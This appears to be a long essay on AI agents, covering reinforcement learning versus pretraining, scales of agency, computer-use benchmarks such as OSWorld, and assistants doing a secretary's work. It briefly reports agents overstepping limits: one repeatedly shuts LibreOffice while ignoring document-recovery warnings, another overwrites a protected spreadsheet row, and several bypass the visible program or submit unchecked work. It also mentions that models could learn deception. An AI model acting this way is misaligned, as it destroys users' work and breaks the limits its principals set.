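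Computation may be a poor measure of what a model learns, however. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord makes the comparison in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Late in pretraining, each token offers the model about three bits. In reinforcement learning on a pass-or-fail task, the model gets at most one bit per attempt, and an attempt at a long task can take a million tokens. This supports Barak's case, though Ord warns that these figures are upper limits, and that learning whether a task succeeded is worth more than learning the exact wording of a stranger's comment. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, a reply to a related essay by Ord, notes that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales.

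A better test is to compare models before and after reinforcement learning. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with small models that learned chess from human games and then practised on puzzles. The better a model predicted human moves, the better it played after reinforcement learning. The best share of computation to use for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% to 28% as total computation increased. On easy puzzles, practice mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard ones, it brought out some correct moves that the model had given a probability below 5%, but also reinforced wrong ones. Cursor found the same dependence on pretraining in a coding model. But its Composer 2 also scored higher on the best of several attempts, which suggests that it had learned to solve problems it could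 not solve before.

Barak was right that prediction is an indispensable base, and Gwern makes much the same point in an essay, calling reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch". But the agent layer is no longer thin, and training it can improve skills beyond the tasks practised. Ord expected reinforcement learning to produce deep but narrow skills, whereas *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) found that training a model on coding tasks also improved its results in mathematics, general reasoning and other agent tasks.

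### Scoring the 2012 prediction

Eleven years after Karnofsky's critique, a forum post titled *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* asked readers who had been right. One respondent credited Karnofsky with foreseeing something like generative AI so early, but thought Gwern was proving right, because developers were turning these models into agents as fast as they could.

That judgement looks better now than it did in 2023. Karnofsky's description suited the ChatGPT of 2022, but all the leading companies have since built and sold agents, first for programmers and then for people who want help with errands. Gwern's forecast has clearly been the more accurate one about products.

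Another commenter made a point missing from both forecasts, that language models mostly don't take requests the way a machine does in an older story about AI risk. Told to fill a cauldron, that machine floods the room to be extra sure the cauldron is full. Language models mostly understand that "fill the cauldron" means a reasonable amount of water and no harm to anyone, probably because they learned from the way people write. The same commenter conceded that the problem might begin only with superintelligent systems, and another pointed out that a model could learn deception from its training data.

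The sale of agents does not settle that dispute, because an agent can choose its own steps towards a goal that someone else supplied. Prime Agent, for example, rewrote its own software, but the company had set it that task. Reinforcement learning could produce a model that carries out requests well, or one that has come to value something else that accompanied the reward, and both might sell equally well.

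Training does produce behaviour that nobody asked for. While Cursor was training Composer 2, the model began leaving long passages of its reasoning in code comments, and at times it used none of its tools except the terminal. The researchers added rewards to correct this. A model can have bad working habits like these without having any aim beyond the task. Testing for such an aim requires experiments in which the aim and the request would lead to different actions.

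## The view that agency comes in degrees

Karnofsky and Gwern disagreed about whether people would want tools or agents, but both mostly treated these as two kinds of system. Many researchers now think a system can have more or less agency. For them, the useful question about the manager's assistant is how much of an agent it is, and in what respects.

This view appeals partly because people don't agree on where an agent begins. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) recalls that in 1995 the computer scientists Wooldridge and Jennings called "what is an agent?" an embarrassing question for their field. Singapore acknowledged in its January 2026 rules for agentic AI that there was still no consensus, according to *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026). *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) quotes OpenAI's definition,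 which covers systems that independently accomplish tasks for a user, and Anthropic's, which requires the model to direct its own process and use of tools. A program that fetches, summarises and files email in a fixed order could be an agent under OpenAI's definition but not under Anthropic's.

### Four dimensions

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), by the philosophers Kasirzadeh of Carnegie Mellon University and Gabriel of Google DeepMind, gives the most detailed scale. It compares seven definitions from computer science and arrives at four properties: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Each has levels from 0 to 5, and a system's four scores make up its "agentic profile". The levels and scores below come from this paper.

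The levels of autonomy follow the car industry's scale for self-driving vehicles. An A.1 system automates a single task. An A.2 system handles a range of tasks, but the principal has to stay engaged and ready to take over. An A.3 system does most tasks independently and needs the principal only for critical decisions. An A.4 system needs no help in certain circumstances. An A.5 system operates without oversight in all circumstances, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider undesirable unless the system's effects are wholly contained and its capabilities are aligned and significantly limited.

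On the goal complexity scale, a GC.1 system pursues one goal directly, and a GC.2 system pursues one through a more complicated sequence of actions. A GC.3 system breaks a goal into subgoals, and a GC.4 system has to balance and order many subgoals. A GC.5 system can also generate its own goals without limit and interpret vague objectives. On the generality scale, G.1 covers one task, G.2 a family of related tasks such as board games, G.3 several domains that need different mental abilities, G.4 most human cognitive domains, and G.5 all of them.

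Efficacy, the ability to perceive and change an environment, takes two judgements. One is how much the system can change, and the other is what kind of environment it works in. A simulated environment has fixed boundaries and can often be reset. In a mediated one, the system affects the outside world only through people who interpret its output and act on it. In a physical one, it handles tangible objects itself, and nobody can simply reset the results. The level is where the row and column meet:

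| Environment | Observation only | Minor impact | Intermediate impact | Comprehensive impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

For any system that can do more than observe, the level in the table is i + e − 1, where i is 1, 2 or 3 for minor, intermediate or comprehensive impact, and e is 1, 2 or 3 for the three environments. One step up in impact therefore raises the level as much as one step towards the physical world. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the levels as rough guides. They say that the weights may need adjusting and that speed, scale or reversibility could be added.

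They used the scales to profile four systems, all of them old by now:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | A.3 | E.1 | GC.2 | G.1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | A.2 | E.2 | GC.3 | G.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | A.3 | E.3 | GC.4 | G.3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | A.4 | E.4 | GC.4 | G.2 |

AlphaGo chose its own moves but could affect only a game of Go. Waymo's car acts more independently than Claude did, and its actions have more serious consequences, but it only drives. Neither Claude nor the car is simply "more of an agent" than the other, which is a good reason to rate systems on several dimensions rather than give them a single score. Claude's tools and better reasoning put it one level above ChatGPT on every dimension except generality.

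### One model in four settings

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that the same model's profile may vary greatly with its tools. To see which scores vary, suppose the manager's firm puts one current model into four harnesses. In all four, the assistant may work alone but must consult the manager on critical decisions. The scores are the writer's own, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel might choose others.

| Setting | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
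|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat only | A.2 | E.2 | GC.4 | G.3 |
| Editor with one file, changes marked for the author | A.3 | E.2 | GC.4 | G.3 |
| Secretary with email and small payments | A.3 | E.3 or E.4 | GC.4 | G.3 |
| Programmer with a terminal on a disposable copy | A.3 | E.3 | GC.4 | G.3 |

Goal complexity and generality stay the same in every harness because the model's planning ability and knowledge don't change. (Someone who counted only what the assistant can carry out might put chat at GC.3 and the one-file editor at G.2.) Autonomy rises once, when the manager no longer has to copy each answer to where it belongs. After that, it depends on the approval rule, which the example holds fixed. Efficacy keeps changing with access, although the editor scores no higher than the chatbot because a person still decides what happens to the text.

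In this example, efficacy mostly measures what the manager has allowed. When people talk about each other, they usually distinguish a person's agency from what that person is allowed to do. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) points out that a brain doesn't lose its capacity for agency because the body can't carry out what it intends. A regulator still has good reason to include access, because a model with a company card can do damage that the same model in a chat window can't. But anyone who wants to know whether the model itself is an agent should probably disregard most of the efficacy score.

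*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes dimensions that come closer to this: how rigid a system's preferences are, how independently it operates, and how persistently it holds on to a goal. The paper proposes measuring them from patterns inside the model and setting legal upper limits on them. Giving a model access to a mailbox wouldn't by itself make its preferences more rigid.

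### An email has no row

The secretary gets two efficacy scores because its work doesn't fit neatly anywhere in the table. A card payment really transfers money, so it isn't simulated, but it passes between computers without a person having to interpret it and moves no physical object. An email looks mediated because it works through the people who read it, but once the assistant decides to send it, nobody has a chance to stop it before it reaches colleagues' inboxes.

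Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's introductory example of efficacy has the same problem. They contrast a financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that executes trades worth millions. The first is plainly mediated, but no row of the scale fits the second. They also gave Claude E.3 because it works mainly in a mediated environment, while acknowledging that it could affect the world more directly by calling other software. By that precedent, the secretary gets E.3, or E.4 if an irreversible payment is treated like an action in the physical world.

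The equal weighting is also a problem. The programmer has nearly complete control of a disposable copy, and comprehensive impact in a simulated environment is rated E.3. The secretary may get the same rating for being able to email the whole company and spend its money, even though someone can make another copy if the programmer wrecks the first.

This looks fairly easy to fix. Before naming their three types, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that environments differ in how long changes last, whether anyone can reverse them, and what they mean for other people. If those properties were scored directly, the disposable copy would score near the bottom. An invitation that reveals a confidential reason to eight colleagues would score high, because nobody can undo the disclosure.

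The top level of goal complexity, GC.5, is harder to defend because it combines two very different abilities, interpreting vague objectives and generating goals without limit. "Move Thursday's meeting" is a vague objective that any competent secretary has to interpret. An assistant that does this well has the first ability without the second, which is the one that worries people. The dot that noticed a price cut and prepared a refund request is somewhere in between, because it found a new goal but stayed within its user's evident interests.

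Lassiter and Bent object to the generality scale because its levels depend on "mastery" of tasks, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel never define mastery. Lassiter and Bent suggest borrowing the definition from behavioural research, where mastery means reaching a set accuracy a set number of times. Without such a standard, an assistant that can attempt all three jobs might be rated G.3 whether it succeeds 60% or 99% of the time.

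### Bent's five dimensions

Brinnae Bent of Duke University argues in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) that agency comes in degrees, but that a system must meet three requirements to count as an agent at all. It must change its environment in a lasting and measurable way, pursue objectives through plans of several steps, and keep some representation of its environment between interactions. Simple chatbots don't meet this minimum. Bent treats language models with tools as an edge case that depends on the details of each product.

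Systems that pass are rated threshold, intermediate or advanced on five dimensions: environmental interaction, goal-directed behaviour, learning and adaptation, autonomy, and temporal coherence (staying consistent over time through memory). Bent rates a personal assistant that remembers preferences, keeps a calendar, plans travel and makes calls as intermediate on everything except learning, where it only reaches the threshold. A robot vacuum cleaner matches it on autonomy and temporal coherence, because it works unattended and remembers its map, but rates lower on environmental interaction and goal-directed behaviour.

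Treating memory separately suits a secretary's work. An editing assistant that returns a marked-up file and then forgets the author would probably fail Bent's minimum, however good its edits were. A programming assistant clearly plans and changes things, but if an "interaction" means a whole session, it qualifies only if it retains its knowledge of the project for the next one.

Bent's dimensions do not include generality. An assistant that could only write code might score as high as one that did all three jobs, so a high score wouldn't make it a general-purpose agent. Bent's environmental interaction dimension also measures how sophisticated a system's actions are, whereas Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy is meant to measure their consequences. An assistant working as a secretary might need very little sophistication to make a disastrous payment.

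Lassiter and Bent have since collected ways to measure the five dimensions, with generality now listed as one component of learning and adaptation. One measure, from Meshkov, divides the number of steps in which an agent uses earlier information correctly by the number of steps that need it. The proposed target is at least 0.95 for tasks of two or three steps, but only 0.70 for tasks of eight or more. If ten later steps in the manager's request depend on the corrected growth figure of 4%, an assistant that used it in seven of them would meet the target, and three passages could still contain the old figure of 13%. Measures like these make claims about agents easier to compare, but an office would have to set its own passing mark.

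### Whether the scale hides a threshold

Some philosophers object that agency comes in degrees only above some threshold, and that language models fall below it. Chai and Railton (2025) take the opposite view in a University of Michigan working paper, *Agency in Humans and AI*. They list seven capacities, including representation, planning and learning, each a matter of degree. They see little reason to deny that a robot vacuum, or a sponge larva swimming towards light, is an agent of a very limited sort. A critic could reply that if a robot vacuum has a place on the scale, the scale must measure something other than agency.

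One proposed line between agents and non-agents comes from enactivism, which grounds agency in how living things maintain themselves. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) summarises its conditions. An agent must produce its own boundaries, have standards that come from its own conditions of existence, and actively regulate its exchanges with its surroundings. *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) applies these conditions and concludes that language models are not agents. Giving a model access to a mailbox or a terminal wouldn't help it meet them.

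A language model picks its words partly at random from a set of probabilities. Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that this is not choosing, because the model doesn't own the result as a commitment or act for reasons. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) compares such a system to a recording of courtroom testimony. The recording and the witness may produce identical words, but only the witness has a duty to tell the truth.

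These arguments are most persuasive about responsibility. If the secretary's email reveals a secret, blaming the software seems pointless, and the manager or the vendor will have to answer for it. On any of these accounts, all three assistants are instruments, and "general-purpose agent" is the wrong name for them. But the accounts don't help predict whether the email will go out. The recording is a poor comparison here, because it can't look up Thursday's calendar, find a clash and try Friday. The broader definition is more useful for questions about what an assistant will do with its access.

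Fourie adds that a profile shows how much agency a system has but not which type, and distinguishes moral from legal agency. Legal agency is the capacity to create rights and duties through one's actions, which a corporation has and a newborn lacks. The distinction matters most for the secretary, whose booking or payment may commit the manager to something. An unaccepted edit or a code change awaiting review commits nobody. Fourie considers it controversial to treat an individual AI system as a legal agent in its own right.

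*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Dias Ferreira, 2026) also sets a minimum, but software could meet it. To be an agent at all, a system needs all of perception, intent, constraints, feedback and some way of weighing what matters at the moment. Above that minimum, agency grows with the ability to decide whether to act at all. In Dias Ferreira's example, an assistant receives a critical alert from work, a burst of messages about a school event, and a warning that its user hasn't moved for hours. It should raise the alert, save the health warning for a pause and summarise the messages later. If the messages said that a child was on the way to hospital, they should come first.

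Dias Ferreira's account separates the secretary from the other two jobs better than the four-dimension profiles do. Editing and programming assistants usually begin with a task, whereas a secretary watching a mailbox has to judge whether each message deserves an interruption. Two assistants could have the same four scores even if one interrupted the manager needlessly and the other waited when appropriate. The account is purely theoretical, however.

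People who have to decide what counts as an agent end up setting cutoffs even when they start from a scale. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) used Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's dimensions, among other work, to set entry requirements for *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a catalogue of products. A product needed at least intermediate autonomy, which they equate with the "collaborator" level on a five-level scale of user roles. It had to make at least three tool calls on its own, choose its tools, have write access to a computer, and handle vague instructions. After also checking for impact and practicality, they kept 30 of 95 candidates.

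Under these rules, the model in the chat window is not an agent, but the same model counts as one when it has the secretary's or the programmer's access. The one-file editor probably doesn't qualify, because it has hardly any tools to choose from. The figure of three tool calls is arbitrary, but outsiders can check whether a product meets it. Staufer and colleagues also required products to be general-purpose in practice. They excluded GitHub Copilot as a narrow coding tool. They included Claude Code, although Anthropic advertises it for programming, because it can do many other kinds of tasks by writing and running code.

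## Whether using a screen and keyboard makes an assistant general

An argument similar to the one for treating Claude Code as general-purpose applies to assistants that use a screen and keyboard. Developers build nearly all office software for a person who looks at a screen, types and moves a mouse. An assistant that can do the same needs only one interface to reach the calendar, the report, the sales table and any program the company buys later.

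In *ACT-1* (2022), Adept, a start-up that trained models to operate software, made an early case that general intelligence was best understood as the ability to do "anything a human can do in front of a computer". Four years later this view had become a selling point. *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Franzen, 2026) reported that OpenAI designed Astra to navigate software much as a person does, so that developers needn't build a separate connection to every application. The company suggested that the model probably marked the start of artificial general intelligence.

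An assistant that can access a program is not necessarily good at the work people do with it, and the argument gives this difference little attention. How much the difference matters depends on how well models operate a screen and what they do in unfamiliar software.

### From screenshot to click

Computer use means operating ordinary software by reading the screen and sending mouse movements and keystrokes. It runs in the same loop that handles tool calls, but the results come back as screenshots instead of text.

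Suppose the manager's calendar program offers no function for moving a meeting. The harness takes a screenshot, perhaps 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, and sends it to the model with the request. The model locates Thursday's meeting and replies with an action, such as a double click 840 pixels from the left edge and 412 from the top. The harness carries out the click, waits a moment and takes another screenshot. If the meeting's details have opened, the model clicks on the date and types Friday's. If they haven't, the model has to work out why and try something else. After the model saves the change, a final screenshot should show the meeting on Friday.

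Adept's ACT-1 used a browser extension to give the model a custom rendering of each page. The model chose among the page's buttons and fields instead of points in a picture, so it did not have to work out where on the screen to click. This method works only where software can list those buttons and fields.

### Where the loop breaks

Models used to have serious trouble clicking accurately. ScreenSpot-Pro tests whether a model can find small targets in screenshots of professional software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 92.7% for the new model, up from 76.9% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If a task needed ten such clicks and the model couldn't correct any of them, at those rates the new model would have a 47% chance of hitting every target and its predecessor a 7% chance. In practice, the model can usually see a miss in the next screenshot. The harmful misses are those that look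 like hits, such as when the model opens the neighbouring appointment and moves that one instead.

A screenshot also goes out of date. One task in *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) involves a travel site with a promotional pop-up that drifts across the page. A person closes it easily, but the model clicks where the close button was in the screenshot, and the button has moved by the time the click arrives.

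Slow pages cause the opposite problem, because the screenshot can arrive too early. Most harnesses take two or three seconds to carry out an action and return a screenshot, which happens to give the program time to respond. When Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) cut this delay to between 2 and 28 milliseconds in *cua-speedrun*, GPT-6 Astra's average time per task rose from 89.5 to 99 seconds. After opening a "Save As" window, for instance, the model received a screenshot without the window and requested another 5.8 seconds later. It could have requested a wait of a tenth of a second, but current models aren't good at judging such pauses.

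Unexpected messages can cause worse problems than wasted time. XLANG Lab describes an agent that met a prompt it hadn't expected, repeatedly shut down the office program LibreOffice, and ignored the warnings about recovering documents. Logins are another obstacle, because a website may require a password, a code from the user's phone, or proof that the visitor is human. OpenAI's Operator handed control back to its user at such points. XLANG Lab built its own copies of 31 web services instead of using live sites, partly because real ones change their layouts and block automated visitors. Its scores therefore don't reflect some of the problems an agent would face in an office.

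On long tasks, however, agents seldom fail because of clicking errors. XLANG Lab found that they forgot conditions in the original instructions, overlooked messages that arrived partway through, guessed when they should have asked, and submitted work without checking it. They spent under 7% of their effort detecting and repairing their own errors. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, two leading models of early 2026, fully completed 20–24% of the tasks that would take a person less than 45 minutes. Neither completed any that would take more than 163 minutes.

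### Screen, tool call or command line

A tool call can move the meeting in one request, and the reply shows whether it worked. On the screen, the same change may take half a dozen actions, any of which can go wrong. The command line, where a program runs typed commands, is even better for bulk work. One command can search 400 files for the old growth figure, or rerun the manager's script and return the exact error message.

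Using a screen is slow mainly because every turn needs a screenshot, a reply from the model and a wait. Harnesses can save time by letting the model send several actions in one reply. When Aggarwal and colleagues restricted Astra to one action per reply, its score on short desktop tasks stayed at 91.6%, but the average time rose from 127 to 183 seconds. More reasoning can also save time. Gemini 3 Flash Preview took 492 seconds per task on its lowest reasoning setting and 268 on the middle one. On the lowest setting, it kept repeating actions that didn't work, such as trying to enter spreadsheet text through key combinations.

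Models differ in how much they use the screen when they have a choice. XLANG Lab found that GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, file operations and direct requests to other software, while Opus 4.7 divided its effort about equally between these and the screen. GPT-5.5 produced about a quarter as much text per task as Opus, and it scored zero on 19% of tasks against 31% for Opus. But Opus completed more tasks in full, 18.2% against 13% in its better configuration. The models differ in many other ways, so these figures don't isolate the effect of using the screen.

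In one task, the agent had to record approved purchases in a spreadsheet while colleagues kept changing the rules in a team chat. GPT-5.5 edited the underlying file directly instead of using the spreadsheet program, and overwrote a protected row. Opus relied more on the visible program and kept the spreadsheet intact, but it overlooked an approval. Programs often enforce rules on screen that their files don't, but seeing the screen doesn't help a model keep track of a conversation.

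Tool calls have a different limitation because somebody has to build each tool. OpenAI's dots connect to thousands of apps, but a company's twenty-year-old expenses system probably isn't among them. Even when a tool exists, a model has to recognise when to use it. On OSWorld-MCP, a benchmark that provides both screen control and ready-made tools, Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, scored 43.3% with up to 50 steps and had a tool invocation rate of only 36.6%.

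Current assistants therefore mix all three methods. For the manager's request, an assistant would sensibly use a tool call for the calendar, the command line for the script, and the screen for the expenses system or for checking that the repaired chart looks right. Professional work seems to divide in a similar way. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes Agents' Last Exam, which has more than 1,000 tasks from 55 professional subfields and lets agents use both a screen and a terminal. By XLANG Lab's count, graphical software is the main tool in only 34% of the exam's public tasks. The screen is most valuable for programs that an assistant can't reach any other way, which is a narrower role than the universal-interface argument implies.

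### OSWorld and the human baseline

Researchers were training programs to use a screen and keyboard before today's language models existed. In 2017 Tianlin Shi, Andrej Karpathy and colleagues released World of Bits, in which programs did small web tasks by clicking and typing. The programs learned from human demonstrations and from trial and error, and they performed well below people. In 2023 Geunwoo Kim, Pierre Baldi and Stephen McAleer showed that a general language model could do many such tasks after a handful of examples, by reading the page's code as text and criticising its own plans. Anthropic then released computer use for Claude in October 2024, and OpenAI released Operator in January 2025.

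By then researchers had a more realistic test, *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), with 369 tasks on real operating systems, many of them involving several programs at once. Each task has an instruction, a saved copy of a computer in a particular state, and a script that inspects the computer afterwards (*Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents*, 2026). The agent can reach the result by any route, since the script checks only the computer's final state.

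People completed 72.4% of the tasks. They were computer science students who hadn't seen the tasks or the software before, so experienced users would presumably do better. The best model in the original paper completed 12.24%, and the best result on tasks that combined several applications was 6.57%.

Progress was slow at first and then very fast. Greverse, a technology site, lists Claude models' scores as 14.9% in October 2024, 28% in February 2025 and 72.5% in February 2026. These scores are only roughly comparable because XLANG Lab revised the benchmark during that period, as it announced in *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025). Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which copies the official results, shows that by August Claude Fable 5 had reached 86% and the leading system of any kind had reached 90.2%.

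Models have also caught up with people on speed. Aggarwal and colleagues found that Astra, on its low reasoning setting, scored 90.8% on 50 selected OSWorld tasks and took about 90 seconds per task. People need roughly two minutes for a typical OSWorld task.

Epoch AI takes a near-perfect OSWorld score to mean that a model can carry out simple, realistic tasks in Linux-based environments. That covers a fair amount of clerical work, but these two-minute tasks rarely require remembering a condition from an hour ago or noticing that a new message has changed the job.

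### Tasks that take an hour or more

OSWorld 2.0, which XLANG Lab released in June 2026, consists of 108 longer tasks. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim through an old company portal. It follows a written guide, collects receipts from email, matches them to bank charges and finds the employee's details in an earlier report. A new email may change the claim while the agent is working, and if the evidence is inconsistent, the agent should ask the user.

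Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average. Agents get one score for the average share of checkpoints they meet and another for the share of tasks in which they meet all of them. XLANG Lab found that Claude Opus 4.8, which had scored 83.5% on the older benchmark, met 54.8% of checkpoints on average but completed only 20.6% of tasks.

Later systems have done much better. Steel tracks results that companies report for themselves:

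| System | Share of checkpoints met | Tasks completed in full | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | XLANG Lab's own test, June 2026 |
| Simular's Sai | 73.0% | 28.25% | Company's own test |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | – | Only tasks that work offline |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Modified tasks and grading |

The conditions differ too much for a strict ranking. By November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* had reported that the company's newest model passed 89.3% of checkpoints on the offline tasks of OSWorld 2.1, a revised version of the benchmark. Opus 5.5 scored 87.2%, Gemini 4 Carbon 81.5% and Astra 79.5%.

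The cost has fallen as well. In June, XLANG Lab spent about $72 per task on Opus 4.8. In September, Aggarwal and colleagues tested Astra on 52 of the tasks. On its high setting, it scored 75% and took about 15 minutes and $7.39 per task. A skilled person working for an hour and a half would nearly always cost more.

An average share of checkpoints can make an assistant look better than it is. If Fable 5.1 completed 41.7% of tasks and met 77.9% of checkpoints overall, it met about 62% of the checkpoints in the tasks it didn't complete. Such work is easy to mistake for finished work. An expense claim with the right receipts and the wrong account code looks much like a correct one, and somebody has to find the error. The full-completion score is closer to what a manager wants to know, but the high scores of November 2026 are not full-completion scores.

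### What the interface leaves out

The history of OSWorld is good evidence against inferring that an assistant is general because it can use a screen and keyboard. The models of 2024 could send mouse clicks and keystrokes to the same desktop programs as the models of 2026, but they completed only about an eighth of the tasks, compared with nearly nine-tenths for the recent models. The interface was much the same, so the improvement must have come mostly from better models and harnesses.

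Agents can also operate specialised software without doing the work correctly. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, agents had to rebuild a support bracket from an engineering drawing in FreeCAD, a program for designing parts. They could open the program, read the dimensions and produce a plausible bracket, but the geometry was wrong. Similarly, a person who has never done technical drawing could use the mouse and keyboard but would not know which surfaces the dimensions refer to.

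How long a task takes a person only partly explains how hard it is for a model. XLANG Lab compared the two using five models. Among tasks that take people less than half an hour, only 11.1% were easy for the models, meaning that they met more than 70% of the checkpoints on average. On 44.4%, they met fewer than 30%. Many of these tasks required the agent to react to movement or to check an image or video by eye.

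OpenAI's own plans also suggest that access to a screen isn't enough by itself to make an assistant competent. In *Advancing computer use with Ironclad* (2026), OpenAI names specialised business software as its next goal and describes training its models on the workflows of Ironclad, which makes contract software. OpenAI would have little reason to work through the industry one partner at a time if models that could operate a screen could already do the work. But new employees also need training on unfamiliar systems, and what a model learns from contracts may help it with insurance claims. The partnership doesn't show how far the training will carry over.

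There is also real evidence that Astra is not a narrow system. Aggarwal and colleagues report that it scored above 90% on two further benchmarks, one made up of long tasks and the other of tasks that depend on a user's personal files and history, although other AI models graded the results. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which covers 55 professional subfields.

ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to testing agents on unfamiliar tasks. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, it gives agents games that are new to them and scores them on how efficiently they work out the rules. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8%. Using OpenAI's harness, which changed two settings, GPT-6 Astra later scored 99.9%, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, found that it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. With the foundation's standard harness,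 the same model scored 62.7%, according to Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

Even the lower score is about twice Opus 5's, so Astra can learn new rules from experience. The two scores differ, so some of this ability depends on the software around the model. The games are also much simpler than an accounting system. They have few controls and a clear sign of success, and a player can start again after a mistake, whereas a mistake in an accounting system can send a wrong invoice to a client.

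A more direct test would change the software and keep the job the same. Researchers could build two calendar programs with identical functions, one that resembles a popular product and another with new names, a new layout and a different order of steps, and give both to the assistant and to people who knew only the popular design. If people's success rate fell from 90% to 81% while the assistant's fell from 90% to 45%, people would have kept nine-tenths of their skill and the assistant only half. Much of the assistant's earlier score would then have come from familiarity with one product. OSWorld 2.0 can't provide this comparison because its web services keep the same layout for every agent.

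Such a test would need to prevent agents from bypassing the interface. In XLANG Lab's audit, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible program in about a third of tasks, for example by extracting data directly from the browser. That may be a good way to finish a task, but editing a calendar's files doesn't show that an agent can use the calendar program.

The researchers would then have to repeat the comparison with drawing programs, accounting systems and contract software. An assistant that kept as much of its skill as people do in all of these, and improved with practice about as quickly, would be general in Adept's sense. It would still lack any information that never appears on a screen, such as the manager's knowledge that one of Thursday's guests needs careful handling.

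## Whether an assistant can do a secretary's work

A secretary who has worked for a manager for a year knows which meetings the manager would be happy to miss and which subjects to avoid with which people. A new assistant has to find this out from the manager's records, ask, or guess.

### One booking, from request to confirmation

Suppose the manager writes, "Book lunch with Anna next week, somewhere good." An assistant with access to the manager's email, calendar, card and phone line might proceed like this:

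| Step | What the assistant does | What the manager never said |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the guest | Finds three Annas in the contacts | This is the client whose contract is about to end |
| Choose a day | Finds Tuesday and Thursday free | The manager keeps Tuesday free to prepare for the board |
| Choose a restaurant | Looks through past bookings and card payments | Anna is vegetarian and can't hear well in noisy rooms |
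| Write to Anna's office | Offers Thursday at 12:30 | Anna shouldn't learn that the manager is worried about the contract |
| Handle the reply | Learns that Anna can only do Friday at noon | This lunch matters more than Friday's internal review |
| Reserve a table | Phones the restaurant, which wants a £50 deposit | The manager will pay a deposit for a client |
| Confirm | Sends the invitation and fills in the calendar | Colleagues can read the calendar, so the entry shouldn't mention the contract |
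| Keep watch | Sees on Thursday night that Anna's train line will be closed | This is worth disturbing the manager at home |

Some of these facts are probably in old emails. The manager could supply the others, but answering eight questions about one lunch would take longer than booking it. A good secretary guesses most of the answers and asks only about the one or two where a wrong guess would cause serious trouble.

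Assistants carry out individual steps more reliably than they complete whole tasks. *EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026) gave eight model configurations 206 tasks in a simulated mailbox with a calendar, contacts and a to-do list. To pass a task, a model had to earn at least half the marks and meet every requirement marked as critical. A program checked the results of most tasks, and another model judged how well the work met the request. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best and passed 33.5% of the tasks, although 99.7% of its tool calls ran without an error. It passed eight of the nine tasks about folders but only two of the 12 that involved changing the calendar.

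The pass rate deserves less weight than the gap between it and the success rate of the tool calls. The models are older than the assistants of autumn 2026, and each attempted the tasks only once. The benchmark also has flaws. For 54 of the tasks, the models lacked a necessary tool or had the wrong person's mailbox, yet Sonnet passed 48% of those and only 28% of the rest. This suggests lenient grading, perhaps because the judging model alone graded a larger share of the 54. Searches also kept returning the original messages after a model changed the mailbox, so a model that checked its changes might have found no sign of them.

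### Remembering people and their preferences

In December, an assistant can remember a detail from a conversation in March only if that detail is in the text its model receives. Harnesses supply such details mainly through stored notes and retrieval. With stored notes, the model writes a note, such as "prefers morning trains", in a file that the harness adds to later sessions. With retrieval, the harness searches old emails, documents and conversations for relevant passages and adds only those. Users can also write standing instructions. *Your AI agent will run your errands* (MK, 2026) describes files, often named soul.md, that specify an agent's identity, its values and what it must not do without asking.

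These methods can fail without anyone noticing. In March, the model may not record Anna's remark about noise because it seems unimportant. A note about the manager's habits may be out of date after a promotion. Retrieval may miss the relevant email, since "somewhere good" has little obvious connection with a complaint about hearing.

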